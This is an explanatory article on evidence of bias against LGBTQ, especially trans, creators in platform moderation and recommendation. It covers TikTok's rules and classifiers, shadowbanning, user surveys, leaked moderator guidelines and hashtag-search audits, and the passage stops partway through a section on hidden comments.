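# Bias against LGBTQ creators in content moderation and recommendation on social platforms

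## What can a platform do to a post, and what would count as bias?

Social media companies decide which posts to delete, which to keep from minors and which to recommend to strangers. Lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer (LGBTQ) creators on TikTok, Tumblr, YouTube, Instagram and other platforms have long complained that these decisions go against them more often than against other people. Many of the complaints come from trans creators, people whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth, including non-binary people who call themselves trans. Leaked rules, company admissions and outside tests have confirmed some of the complaints. Others rest on a creator's impression that fewer people are watching, and nobody outside the company can check why.

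A platform can reduce a creator's audience through content moderation or its recommender, and the loss looks much the same to the creator either way. Content moderation means removing, labelling, age-restricting or otherwise limiting posts and accounts. The recommender is the software that chooses which posts each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch or react to.

### From upload to appeal

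Sam is an invented creator, a trans man who had surgery six weeks ago to flatten his chest. He films himself shirtless, points out his scars, explains how he slept and when he could lift a kettle again, and uploads the video to TikTok. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company sent to the state's attorney general in April, gives a detailed public description of what happens to a video after upload.

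On paper the rules favour Sam. TikTok allows before-and-after images of medically necessary surgery and names gender-affirmation surgery as an example, alongside the repair of a cleft lip. It also allows the bare chests of men and boys, expressly including trans and intersex people, and those of non-binary people. (These rules took effect in September 2025. TikTok later announced a replacement for 24 September 2026, according to *Community Guidelines* (2026), a log of changes to the text.)

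The neighbouring rules are stricter. TikTok does not recommend videos that show or promote cosmetic surgery, and only adults may watch them. The same limits apply to real footage in which bleeding is significant or the focus. In some regions, TikTok does not recommend even medical content if it shows certain kinds of body exposure. How TikTok treats a video of an operation therefore depends a good deal on whether the operation counts as gender affirmation or cosmetic surgery, and on whether the person on screen is a man. The footage alone may not show either.

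Before Sam's video goes up, automated tools check its images, sound, title, description and keywords. Much of this work is done by classifiers, which are models that score a post for a category such as nudity or abuse. The platform acts when the score passes a threshold. In a made-up example, nudity scores run from 0 to 1, and the platform deletes anything above 0.95 and sends anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. Sam's clip scores 0.7, so a person reviews it. If the platform lowered the deletion threshold to 0.65, it would catch more pornography but would also delete Sam's clip.

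TikTok says its software removes a post without human review when confidence is high and passes doubtful cases to moderators. The company reserves automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, and gives nudity as an example. But a model may classify a man's chest as a woman's, so his post could be removed without review. VietNamNet's *TikTok rolls out new global rules on content safety and control*, a news report on the 2025 guidelines, reports that TikTok detects and handles over 85% of violations automatically.

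Even if the moderator recognises Sam's clip as a surgery video and lets it through, it can still be removed later. Viewers can report it, and TikTok's systems may send a video back for review simply because many people are watching it. Each extra review is another chance for a mistake, so a group whose posts attract more reports will suffer more mistaken removals, even if reviewers are just as careful with its posts as with anyone else's.

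If a second moderator removes the video for nudity, TikTok notifies Sam and gives a reason. He can appeal, and moderators then decide whether to restore the post.

### The actions, and what the creator hears

People argue most about deletion, but a platform can act on a post in several other ways. *An end to shadow banning* (Leerssen, 2023) explains that some of these actions are much easier to notice than others. When a platform deletes a post or suspends an account, all views and comments stop, and the creator can confirm what happened by asking a friend to look. Making a post harder to find is less noticeable because views and comments only drop, and they fluctuate anyway.

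The table runs roughly from mildest to harshest. It draws on the practices of TikTok and YouTube, and other platforms differ in the details.

| Action | Effect on Sam's video | What Sam normally hears |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | The For You feed, TikTok's main stream of suggested videos, leaves it out. People can still reach it through his page | He has to look. TikTok gives the reason in an analytics menu, which he must first switch on |
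| Hidden from search | People looking for advice on recovery find it far down the results, or not at all | Often nothing, though TikTok promises to list restrictions in its analytics tool |
| Mature label or age restriction | Under-18s cannot watch. On YouTube, neither can anyone who is logged out or has switched on Restricted Mode, an optional filter | YouTube emails the uploader. TikTok again uses the analytics tool |
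| Demonetisation | The video stays online but earns little or no advertising income | YouTube has shown the status of each video since 2018 |
| Removal | Nobody can watch it | A notice with a reason, and a chance to appeal |
| Account suspension | Sam loses the use of his account, for a time or for good | A notice in the app, and usually a chance to appeal |

The order of severity among platform sanctions is debatable. A creator who lives on sponsorship may mind losing recommendations far more than losing advertising income. Leerssen argues that hidden reductions in visibility can restrict people more than open removal does, because people cannot contest a sanction they do not know about.

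One action can also lead to another. On TikTok, a video that is removed from the For You feed may also stop earning money. An account that posts many such videos can become ineligible for the feed and harder to find, even though it has broken no rule. TikTok gives strikes for violations. Strikes expire after 90 days, but enough of them in one policy area can lead to a permanent ban.

Platforms can also age-restrict posts that contain no nudity. In a submission to Singapore's regulator, TikTok listed "detailed discussions of mature or complex themes" among the material it keeps from under-18s. Even if Sam wore a shirt, his post could be restricted under that heading if a reviewer thought his account of the operation was frank enough.

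Creators usually call the hidden sanctions "shadowbans". A platform shadowbans a post or account when it reduces its visibility without telling the user. If TikTok dropped Sam's clip from search and gave him no sign of it, that would be a shadowban. Leerssen traces the word to web forums, where it had a narrower meaning. A shadowbanned forum member could still post and see their own posts, but nobody else could see them.

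A lot of arguments about shadowbanning are confused because the word has two meanings. In 2018 Twitter denied that it shadowbanned anyone, and defined the practice as making content undiscoverable to everyone except its author. Leerssen points out that the denial left open whether the company was ranking posts lower without notice. If a creator uses the word for that kind of demotion, the creator who reports being shadowbanned and the company that denies it can both be telling the truth.

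The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a reason when they remove or demote a post, cut off payments or suspend an account. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which in practice means spam. Leerssen reads the law as prohibiting shadowbanning with only limited exceptions.

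Any ranked feed puts some posts below others, so demotion has to mean more than a low rank. Leerssen proposes that a post is demoted when the recommender computes a relevance score from expected engagement and the platform then lowers that score. On that definition, if the recommender predicts that few people will care about Sam's scars, the company has not demoted him and does not have to give him an explanation, even though he has lost his audience.

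### What would count as bias

People use "bias" to mean two things, and American discrimination law has a name for each. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, by rule or by intent. Instructing moderators to keep openly trans creators out of recommendations would be disparate treatment, even if the motive were to protect them from bullies.

Disparate impact means that a rule or system is neutral on its face but burdens one group more than another. Facebook's "real name" policy is an example. It applied to everybody, but trans people are more likely than most to go by a name that is not on their documents, and Facebook often removed their accounts under the policy, according to *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021). This can happen without anyone at the company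 intending to harm trans users. Whether it is unjust depends on what the rule achieves and whether a less burdensome rule would achieve the same thing.

Unequal results can enter at four points on the path that Sam's video took:

- The written rule may itself draw the line in a place that hurts one group, for instance by banning all images of surgical scars.
- The classifier may make more mistakes about some people than others, perhaps because the examples that engineers trained it on included few trans bodies.
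- The people who report or review posts bring their own norms. Haimson and colleagues cite earlier research in which reporting by users worked in favour of the majority, and TikTok feeds its moderators' judgments back into its models, so a reviewer's habit can become the software's.
- The recommender ranks posts by predicted interest. If the first viewers of Sam's clip scroll past because they dislike trans people, the prediction falls, and so may his reach, with no rule or sanction in play.

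The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Improving a classifier does not correct a bad rule, and a company that rewrites its rules, as TikTok did when it named gender-affirmation surgery as acceptable, may still have faulty software.

Researchers call a post a false positive when the platform treats it as breaking a rule it did not break. Sam's clip would be one if a moderator deleted it as nudity. The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding posts that the platform wrongly flags, so if it flags 20 of 1,000 acceptable videos, the rate is 2%. People can often dispute whether a post broke the rule, so Haimson and colleagues also use the term "gray areas." A moderator who calls Sam's operation cosmetic may be misreading the policy or making a defensible call on a vague one.

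The base rate is the share of a group's posts that break a rule. Suppose 3% of fitness influencers' videos and 1% of cooks' videos violate the nudity rule. A moderator who made no mistakes would remove the fitness influencers' videos at three times the rate of the cooks'. A gap in removals therefore does not by itself prove that the platform made more mistakes about one group. A high base rate does not rule out bias either, because the rule determines what counts as a violation. A ban on showing surgical scars, for example, would give trans men a high base rate.

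### How a complaint can miss its cause

Suppose Sam's videos usually get 20,000 views, but the one about his surgery gets 900. He concludes that TikTok is hiding trans content. Researchers call this a folk theory, a user's own explanation of how a hidden system works. The term does not imply that the theory is false. Sam bases his on the video's subject and on other trans creators' accounts of the same thing happening to them.

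But Leerssen lists several innocent causes of a sudden drop. The creator's followers may have found the clip less interesting than his usual ones, rival uploaders may have done unusually well that week, or the company may have changed its ranking method for everyone. TikTok tells creators that low views do not necessarily mean a video broke a rule. This is correct, though it also suits the company.

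Even when a platform has clearly sanctioned a post, the reason may not be the one Sam suspects. TikTok may have restricted his video because a close-up showed blood, and it might have done the same to a video about knee surgery. To find out, he would need to see what happened to comparable posts by people who are not trans, but he mostly sees his own notices and those his friends complain about.

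A platform could also disadvantage trans creators for years without many of them noticing, a possibility that gets less attention. Suppose it wrongly removes 2% of their acceptable posts and 1% of everyone else's. A trans creator who uploads a hundred acceptable videos would lose about two by mistake, and nothing about those two would suggest that another creator would have lost only one. Detecting the disparity requires comparing groups, and the company holds the data needed to do that.

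Reduced visibility is even harder to spot. Leerssen notes that most platforms show creators little beyond total views and reactions, which is not enough to tell a sanction from an ordinary slump. A platform could in theory lower a post's rank gradually, so that no sudden drop reveals the change, or hide the post from only some audiences. Sam's friends might then see his video as usual while strangers never came across it.

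Researchers try to get round this with audits, which are systematic tests of a platform's behaviour, usually run without access to its code. Some use sock puppets, accounts they run themselves to record what the platform shows a user with a given profile. Leerssen reports that such methods, using bots or volunteers, have exposed undisclosed demotions but work best at detecting drastic ones. They also require far more resources than most creators have.

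The number of complaints is a poor guide to the size of the problem for the same reason. Before 2018, YouTube's payment statements did not break income down by video, and creators usually could not tell which of their videos, if any, had lost advertising. Leerssen recounts that when the company began to show the status of each video, creators protested vigorously because they now saw inconsistency and discrimination in the decisions. Complaints may have increased without any change in how YouTube made those decisions.

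## What do surveys of LGBTQ users show?

Platforms rarely let outsiders examine what they remove, so researchers have asked users. In the best-known survey, trans people report many more removals than other people. The results for gay, lesbian and bisexual users are mixed. It is much harder to learn from a questionnaire whether the platforms were wrong to remove the posts.

### Who reports removals

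In the autumn of 2020, Haimson and colleagues surveyed 909 American adults through Prolific, a company that pays people to fill in questionnaires. They sought out trans people, other LGBTQ people, racial minorities and conservatives so that each group would be big enough to compare. At least 151 respondents were trans. Everyone answered two yes-or-no questions: whether, in the past year, they had had content "taken down from a social media site" for reasons they disagreed with, and whether they had lost an account for reasons they disagreed with.

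Among trans respondents, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents, whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth. Trans respondents were also more likely to have lost accounts (19% compared with 10%).

Trans respondents might also differ from the rest in age, income or politics, so Haimson and colleagues ran a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of one trait while holding the others constant. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who say yes for each person who says no, and an odds ratio of 3 means that a group's odds are three times those of the comparison group. The brackets below show the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, there may be no difference.

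| Group | Compared with | Losing content | Losing an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans | Everyone else | 3.22 (2.06–5.07) | 4.01 (2.14–7.55) |
| Lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer | Everyone else | 1.17 (0.79–1.74) | 1.36 (0.76–2.41) |
| Conservative | Moderates | 1.77 (1.04–3.01) | 2.94 (1.48–5.94) |
| Black | White | 1.43 (0.99–2.06) | 2.51 (1.51–4.17) |

The second row shows that being lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer made no clear difference once the model accounted for being trans, although the interval reaches 1.74, which leaves room for a moderate effect. The study is good evidence about what trans people report but weak evidence about LGBTQ creators in general.

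The fourfold figure for account loss mainly describes trans men and trans women. Non-binary respondents had lower odds of losing an account than men did, with a ratio of 0.35. In the model, the combined ratio for someone who is both trans and non-binary is the product of the two ratios, or about 1.4.

### Were the removals mistakes?

Conservatives also reported more removals than moderates, so if a high rate of reported removals proved bias against trans people, it would also prove bias against conservatives.

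To find out what lay behind the numbers, Haimson and colleagues ran a second survey with open-ended questions. They analysed answers from 207 people who had lost a post or an account in the past year and who were conservative, trans or Black. Most came from Prolific or another survey company, and 12 came through social media. Two of the researchers read every answer and labelled it, consulting the platforms' rules as they went, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The main differences were these (some people belonged to more than one group):

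| What the respondent had lost | Conservative (70) | Trans (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A post treated as adult that seemed to follow the rules | 3% | 21% | 8% |
| Criticism of a dominant group, such as men or white people | 1% | 15% | 7% |
| A post about racism or racial justice | 1% | 6% | 11% |
| Clear misinformation | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| A post about Covid-19 | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Nudity or adult content that broke the rules | 14% | 5% | 11% |

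Haimson and colleagues conclude that the platforms were mostly enforcing their rules when they removed conservatives' posts. Facebook banned one man for 30 days after he wrote that he hated LGBT people. Trans respondents described different kinds of removals. One lost a Tumblr selfie with tape covering the chest, which the respondent said the rules allowed. Another came out as trans on Facebook, and the post disappeared within an hour. A third lost pictures and videos of cats, which the site had apparently mistaken for sexual content.

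Haimson and colleagues never saw these posts and acknowledge that they could not confirm the reports. They judged each post by its owner's description, so a respondent's admission that he linked to pornography, or claim that the tape covered everything, could decide whether the post counted as a violation. People who know a platform's exceptions well may also be better at describing their posts in terms that fit those exceptions. The researchers disclose that they are all politically liberal and say they tried to judge the answers without regard to the respondents' politics.

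Some of the labels also depend on a view about what the rules should be. Facebook removed a trans respondent's post reading "Men are trash", which referred to the respondent's own sexual assault. Haimson and colleagues call such posts a grey area, because an insult from a marginalised group does not carry the same power as an insult aimed at one. That is a reasonable argument for changing a rule, but they also observe that platforms often treat attacks on any group alike. Under such a rule, deleting the post was not a mistake. The complaint is then about the rule's disparate impact, and it would be wrong to count the removal as a false positive.

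Only about a fifth of the trans respondents (14 of 66) had lost posts that were treated as adult despite following the rules, the category that most directly fits a false positive, but that was far more than the two conservatives who had. Slightly more trans respondents, 15, had lost political posts, and all three groups had lost those at similar rates.

I trust the answers more on what the posts were about than on whether they broke a rule. Respondents have little reason to invent the subject of a deleted post, and trans and conservative users clearly lost different kinds of material. Someone would have to look at the posts to determine how often the platforms were wrong. In *(In)visible moderation*, Thach, Mayworm and colleagues (2024) relied less on self-report by observing moderation directly in a Reddit forum for trans men and in parts of Twitch, a live-streaming site.

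Two further details limit how much the second survey shows about any one company. Respondents attributed 68% of the content removals to the platform itself, but about 23% to another user acting as a moderator, such as the volunteer who runs a forum. Nearly half of those who had lost content had lost it on Facebook, while only 11 of 200 named TikTok.

Respondents' perceptions of bias do not help distinguish the cases. Ten of the 70 conservative respondents and six of the 66 trans respondents thought the platforms were biased against their group. Members of all three groups said that platforms had deleted their posts but left up similar posts by others.

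### How much people post, and what

The regression did not control for how often people post, and people who post more have more chances to have something removed. If every post had a 1% chance of removal, no matter who wrote it, 26% of people who post 30 times a year would lose at least one post, compared with 45% of people who post 60 times. Those figures nearly match the gap between cisgender and trans respondents. Nobody knows whether the trans respondents posted twice as often, so the survey cannot rule out this explanation.

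The question also covers only removals that the respondent disagreed with, so a group more likely to object to removals will report more of them. Respondents have to recall a year's worth of posts, and they probably remember upsetting removals, such as the deletion of a coming-out post, better than routine ones.

A British survey partly filled the gap by asking people what they posted. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2025), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, analysed answers from 627 TikTok users, all of whom had posted at least once. They too recruited through Prolific, in 2023 and 2024, and they excluded another 200 people who completed the questionnaire but failed at least one attention check. They gave respondents a list of 13 "controversial" topics, drawn from the work of Haimson and colleagues, which included swearing, politics, sex education and minority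 experience. Respondents said which they had posted, which TikTok had removed, and which they believed it had suppressed by limiting the video's audience without removing it.

About 13% reported a removal and 14% reported suppression. In the regression by Ungless and colleagues, straight women and straight non-binary people had about 0.4 times the odds of reporting a removal compared with others of their gender. But straight men had nearly four times the odds of men who were not straight. All the identity traits together explained only about 5% of the variation in who reported a removal. For suppression, the advantage of being straight was smaller. The paper marks this result as significant, but the printed standard error looks too large for it to pass the usual test.

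Of the 99 bisexual respondents, 22% reported a removal, compared with 11.5% of straight respondents and 4.5% of gay respondents. Bisexual respondents were also more likely to have posted on a controversial topic, which, according to Ungless and colleagues, seems to explain why their rate was higher than that of straight respondents. It did not clearly explain the gap between bisexual and gay respondents, but only two gay respondents reported a removal, so that comparison is unreliable.

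Adjusting for controversial posts can hide bias, because posts about minority identity are counted as controversial. If TikTok wrongly removed videos about being queer, bisexual users would lose more videos than straight users because they post more on that subject. An analyst who compared only people with a history of controversial posting could make much of that disparity disappear. The adjustment is useful for ruling out an innocent cause such as swearing, but it is a poor test of whether the platform penalises the subject itself.

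Ungless and colleagues found no significant difference in rates of removal or suppression for trans users, but only 20 of their respondents were trans. The percentages they report imply that five of the 20 (25%) had lost a video, about twice the rate in the whole sample. In a group this small, even a doubling could arise by chance (p = 0.163, meaning a gap that large would appear about one time in six if there were no real difference). The result neither confirms nor contradicts what Haimson and colleagues found.

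The survey could detect differences when groups were larger. The 73 disabled respondents reported significantly more removals and more suppression, and this held among people who had posted on controversial topics. Non-binary respondents also reported more of both than women did, but there were only 24 of them, and Ungless and colleagues do not report the same check for that comparison.

Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that they ran many comparisons without setting out hypotheses in advance, which makes some chance findings likely. They also acknowledge that "censorship" is a loaded word that may have influenced the answers, and that some respondents contradicted themselves, including six straight respondents who reported having offensive posts removed after saying they had not posted any. They warn that a group may suffer harm even if the survey did not find it. They still conclude that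 TikTok is more likely to censor marginalised creators for posts generally regarded as within its guidelines. That conclusion goes beyond their data, because they did not see the posts.

### How a drop in views becomes a theory

Respondents usually have to infer suppression from their view counts. Ungless and colleagues gave very low view counts as an example of a possible sign, so the 14% who reported suppression may include people who answered in good faith but whose videos were unpopular without TikTok having done anything.

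Most people who suspect a shadowban seem to rely on similar evidence. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Nicholas in which 44% of users had concluded they were shadowbanned from a drop in engagement and 42% had checked from a second account. *"What are you doing, TikTok?"* (Delmonaco et al., 2024), an interview study, examines how marginalised users try to prove a shadowban. According to the 2026 audit, people in such interview studies treat a gap in views between comparable posts as definitive proof.

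Such a gap is not definitive evidence, since it can have any of the innocent causes that Leerssen lists. Checking from a second account is better, but what the check shows depends on where the user looks. If a video is missing from its creator's own page, it has been removed or hidden. If it is missing from the second account's feed, the recommender may only have predicted that this viewer would not want it.

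In the University of Michigan summary of the study, co-author Mayworm says that platforms should explain why they suppress certain kinds of content, and should validate users' experiences instead of denying suppression. Explanations would help everyone, but validating users' experiences assumes that the users are right. If a company told Sam exactly what happened to his video, he might learn that he was mistaken.

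Interviews are better at showing how people arrive at their explanations. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, sexual or gender minorities who had each lost a post or account in the past year and disagreed with the decision. The interviewees usually started with an experience that clashed with what they thought the platform was for. For example, a site that advertised its inclusiveness had deleted a post about being trans or ignored a report of abuse. They began to see the platform as hostile, used that hostility to explain later events, and then took those explanations as further evidence of it.

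One non-binary TikTok user noticed that the platform removed harmless videos from small accounts while huge accounts posted footage of murder scenes being cleaned up. The user also believed that large accounts belong disproportionately to white people, and concluded that TikTok favours white creators. Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion depends on both, and the user could not check whether the first held across the whole platform.

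Another interviewee suspected that Facebook was hiding political posts about trans issues and asked friends to like the posts. Few did, and the interviewee vaguely attributed this to suppression. Friends who saw the request and ignored it would have produced the same result, so the test could hardly show whether Facebook was hiding the posts.

Users' beliefs about censorship draw on other people's stories as well as personal experience. Karizat and colleagues (2021) found TikTok users who believed that the platform filters creators by race, body size, disability, class and LGBTQ identity, a belief they named the "Identity Strainer Theory". Simpson and Semaan (2021) found LGBTQ users who thought that TikTok unfairly censored them and showed them a narrow, conventional version of queer life. Ungless and colleagues, who summarise both studies, found that such beliefs can be only loosely tied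 to a person's own experience. Non-binary respondents agreed more strongly than men that TikTok's software censors posts about social justice, yet none of them reported having such a post removed.

DeVito (2021) studied LGBTQ users who were especially concerned about how they present themselves online, and found that they had to keep re-evaluating their folk theories of how platforms work because the platforms kept changing.

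### What users are in a position to know

These users may still be right. Mayworm and colleagues argue that platforms should treat folk theories as fault reports, because the people who form them run into problems that the company may never have looked for. One of their interviewees, a trans man, had photographs of his chest surgery removed from Facebook. He knew that the nudity rules made an exception for such pictures, and he concluded that the software could not tell them from other topless photographs. An outsider can do little more than read the rule, as he had, and see what happens to a post that meets it.

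Instagram removed a non-binary interviewee's topless selfie, and the interviewee concluded that the nudity policy assumed everyone is cisgender. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Instagram's owner Meta, later criticised the policy on similar grounds. Anyone can check a theory about a written rule against its text, but most shadowban theories are about ranking, and those are much harder to check.

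Users can also notice a real change without knowing its cause. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* recounts that in 2018 Twitter's search bar briefly stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, and that in 2020 TikTok sharply reduced how often Black Lives Matter activists' videos appeared in people's feeds. Both companies blamed technical faults. It remained in dispute whether anyone had intended the changes, and the evidence was inside the companies.

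People who compare notes can spot patterns that no individual could, but they are far more likely to hear about posts that were removed than about posts that stayed up. If a hundred members of a forum upload surgery photographs and five have them removed, the five will write about it. Their reports show that the platform wrongly removes such photographs, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens or whether it happens more to trans users than to anyone else.

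### Posts that never go up

Self-report is the right kind of evidence for what creators have stopped posting, because they can say this whether or not their theories about how platforms treat their posts are true.

The people Mayworm and colleagues interviewed most often responded by using coded language. They misspelled words, abbreviated them or used slang in place of terms they thought would trigger the software. One avoided certain phrases when discussing trans issues on Facebook, for fear that Facebook would wrongly flag them as hate speech, and worried that the euphemisms would confuse some of the people who needed to understand them. The man who had lost his surgery photographs stopped posting such pictures, even though the rules allowed them.

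Many of the people Mayworm and colleagues interviewed also used a platform less or left it. That may not be typical, because the researchers chose people who already had a grievance. In the survey by Ungless and colleagues, only about 3% of respondents had quit TikTok, and just one person gave too much moderation as a reason.

Moderation also affects users who have never lost a post. For *The Heteronormative Male Gaze*, Griffin (2024) interviewed 12 queer Instagram users in Berlin, who did not need to have had content removed to take part. They said that rules on sexual content limited how they could express themselves, and that they felt the effects through their friends' posts and their community as well as their own posts. A survey that asks only about respondents' own losses will miss these wider effects.

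Griffin found her interviewees through acquaintances, and they were mostly white, young and English-speaking, so they cannot represent queer Instagram users in general. Their criticism of remedies, however, does not depend on how many users share it. They saw the rules themselves as built around the outlook of straight men, and they did not think explanations and appeals would fix that. An appeal can correct a moderator's misuse of a rule, but it usually does not change the rule.

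In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe marginalised creators' efforts to limit the damage from shadowbanning as invisible labour. They say that lost visibility affects earnings and mental health.

Self-censorship also distorts survey results by reducing the number of removals users report. Once the man with the surgery photographs stops posting them, Facebook has none of his to remove. If he has no other trouble, he can truthfully tell a surveyor a year later that he hasn't lost any content.

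## What has TikTok been shown to have suppressed?

Outsiders have gathered more evidence beyond users' own reports about TikTok than about any other platform. Between 2019 and 2022, journalists obtained parts of its internal rules, and researchers tested its search box and comment filter. TikTok often disputed the motives they suggested but seldom disputed the facts.

### Rules against homosexuality

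TikTok gave its moderators at least three sets of rules, according to leaked documents described in The Guardian's *TikTok's local moderation guidelines ban pro-LGBT content* (September 2019). Moderators called the general set the "loose version". A "strict" set for countries with conservative moral codes had far more detailed rules about nudity, including what proportion of cleavage could show. TikTok also wrote rules for individual countries.

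The Turkish rules had a section on homosexuality. Moderators had to block content showing gay couples kissing, touching or holding hands, news and television about gay groups, and anything that defended gay rights, such as a slogan or a parade. The Guardian found that these restrictions went substantially further than Turkish law required. So did other rules, such as a ban on showing alcohol, which is legal in Turkey.

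The leaked instructions are a clear case of disparate treatment, because a moderator who followed them would block a video of two men holding hands and leave up one of a man and a woman doing the same. The bias can be established without removal statistics, but statistics would still help show how many videos TikTok blocked and how consistently its moderators followed the rule. It is also unclear which countries the bans covered. The Guardian reported bans in "countries" where homosexuality has never been illegal, but it quoted rules on the subject only for Turkey.

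TikTok replied that the rules on LGBTQ content in Turkey were no longer in use, but did not say when it had dropped them. Its owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, had already said it replaced its old guidelines with more local ones in May 2019. The Guardian was not reassured, because the Turkish rules were also local.

### Hiding people to protect them

In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published a second leak, about bullying. *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities* (Köver and Reuter, 2019) drew on internal documents and hours of conversation with a source who had inside knowledge of TikTok's moderation. Köver and Reuter had checked the source's identity and employment contract.

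TikTok told moderators to limit the reach of people it considered "highly vulnerable to cyberbullying", whatever their videos contained. Its written examples were facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome. Moderators marked these videos "Risk 4", which made them visible only in the country of upload and cut a German user's possible audience from a billion to about 5.5 million. Moderators had roughly half a minute to decide whether the person on screen had a condition such as autism.

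A separate list of 24 "special users" included LGBTQ people. Köver and Reuter report that a striking number of the users on it displayed a rainbow flag in their profiles or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary. Others were disabled, or were fat and cheerful about their weight. TikTok marked these accounts "Auto R" to limit their reach. Once one of their videos passed a certain number of views, it was moved to the "not recommend" category and no longer appeared in the For You feed.

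The cap would have been very hard to notice. Moderators typically saw such videos after 6,000 to 10,000 views, so a creator could have seen a video get a fair number of views and then stall, as most videos do. The cap could be applied without removing a post or notifying its creator. Annika, a 21-year-old kindergarten worker on the list who posted dance videos, learned about it from the journalists.

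The documents prove that TikTok capped the reach of particular LGBTQ people because it expected others to bully them, but not that it capped LGBTQ users as a class. Twenty-four accounts is a small number, and the leaked rule named disabilities, not sexual orientation or gender. A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had chosen the approach "at the beginning", had never meant it to last and had since replaced it. According to the documents, it was in force until at least September 2019. TikTok would not say how the rules came about or whether it had consulted disability groups.

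It is debatable whether TikTok's cap on views was bias if the company meant well. The danger of harassment was real. About a year earlier, two of Annika's videos had spread widely, and for two or three months strangers wrote hateful comments, some urging her to kill herself. A cap would probably have spared her some of that abuse, but it would also have kept her videos from some admirers. Annika said the same attention also brought followers who saw her as a role model, and that they had made her stronger.

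TikTok's rule against bullying reduced the targets' audience without asking or telling them. The platform could instead have deleted bullies' comments, suspended their accounts, or given targets tools, such as a switch that turns comments off, and let them decide how much attention they wanted. Constantin Grosch of AbilityWatch, a German disability organisation, told Köver and Reuter that measures against bullying should restrict the acts, not the victims. The purpose may affect how harshly one judges the people who wrote the rule, but the rule hid openly gay teenagers just as much as one written out of dislike would have.

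Köver and Reuter's source said that TikTok employees had repeatedly asked for a better policy and that decision-makers in China had dismissed their requests.

There is also some reason to doubt that protection was the only motive. The Intercept obtained other TikTok documents with instructions for moderators to suppress poor, old and "ugly" people. The stated reason was the need to keep new users and expand the app, with no mention of bullying. TikTok answered that the rules had been an attempt to prevent bullying and were already out of use when The Intercept obtained them. The two sets of documents may simply have had different authors with different aims.

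### Searching for a hashtag

The next piece of evidence came from searches that any user could run, so it did not depend on an insider. In August 2020, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, looked up hashtags, the labels that users attach to videos so that others can find them. *TikTok and WeChat* (Ryan, Fritz and Impiombato, 2020) reported that TikTok was hiding LGBTQ hashtags in at least eight languages. The researchers asked TikTok to comment on hashtags in English, Russian, Arabic, Estonian and Bosnian.

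Testers searched for the Russian word for "gay" on TikTok's website and app and got a blank page. To check whether the tag was unused, they posted a test video with it and tapped the tag. This opened a page of videos with more than 130 million views in total. TikTok had hidden the page from search without removing it.

The block on #GayArab went further. TikTok's website still could not find the hashtag after the researchers posted a video with it, and tapping it in the app led to a page of unrelated material. The same search on Instagram returned 118,000 images.

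Ryan and colleagues also read the code behind the pages and found that TikTok had put most of the LGBTQ tags in the same category as terrorist groups, drugs and swear words. The grouping was careless, but it may mean only that TikTok applied the same search block to all of them. It doesn't show that anyone at the company equated gay people with terrorists.

The block was inconsistent. A casual Arabic word for "gay" worked while the formal one did not, and one grammatical form of "transgender" worked while two others failed. If TikTok's systems had been judging the subject of the videos, these small differences in wording should have mattered little, so the most likely explanation is a carelessly compiled list of forbidden words.

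TikTok said it had restricted some terms because of local laws and others because people mostly used them to look for pornography. It said it had also blocked a couple of English phrases and certain Arabic phrases by mistake, the Arabic ones because part of the phrase could relate to pornography, and that it had fixed these errors. Apart from the Arabic phrases, it did not say which explanation applied to which LGBTQ tags.

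Since 2013, Russia has banned "propaganda" about non-traditional sexual relations aimed at minors, and Ryan and colleagues think TikTok was probably overcomplying with that law when it blocked the Russian tags. But they say the block applied to anyone who searched in Russian, including people living where no such law exists, so local law is a poor justification for it. TikTok could have blocked the tags more selectively. Ryan and colleagues cite an earlier Netzpolitik report that moderators used to label videos of two men kissing "Islam Offence", which blocked them only in certain regions.

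The pornography explanation is more plausible, and it would make this a case of disparate impact. A company that blocks a tag because many people use it to find pornography also hides posts by teenagers who use it to talk about coming out.

The Australian report, which the US State Department helped fund, also argues that ByteDance serves the propaganda aims of the Chinese Communist Party. Readers may discount that argument, but the search results did not depend on it, since anyone could repeat the searches. People had evidently been finding videos with the Russian tag, which had 130 million views, either through the feed or before the block began. The results therefore show that TikTok hid the tag from search, but not that it hid every video carrying the tag.

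In January 2022, a group of students and researchers repeated the exercise more widely for *Mapping Ban and Shadow-Ban on TikTok* (Romano, Faddoul et al., 2022). They translated 47 words about sex, nudity and sexuality and searched for them in 11 countries, using software that disguises a computer's location. Searches for "gay" and "lesbian" failed only in Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In those countries, "gay" worked in English but not in Arabic. For the Arabic word, TikTok showed a warning about hateful behaviour in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and advice to check the spelling in Israel.

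In Poland, Romano and colleagues found that TikTok blocked searches for "queer" but returned results for an anti-gay slur. The project took five days and participants coded the results by hand, so any single odd result deserves some caution. But searches for the Arabic word for "gay" were still failing more than a year after TikTok told Australian researchers that it was reviewing its errors.

### Comments that only their author could see

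In March 2022 three German public broadcasting newsrooms, NDR, WDR and Tagesschau, published a test of whether comments containing certain words appeared on TikTok. Tagesschau's TikTok team had noticed that some users could not see comments it had posted. According to Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, the journalists set up several accounts, posted comments containing 100 different words and phrases, and checked whether the comments appeared. For 19 of the terms, comments failed to appear in at least three attempts from different accounts.

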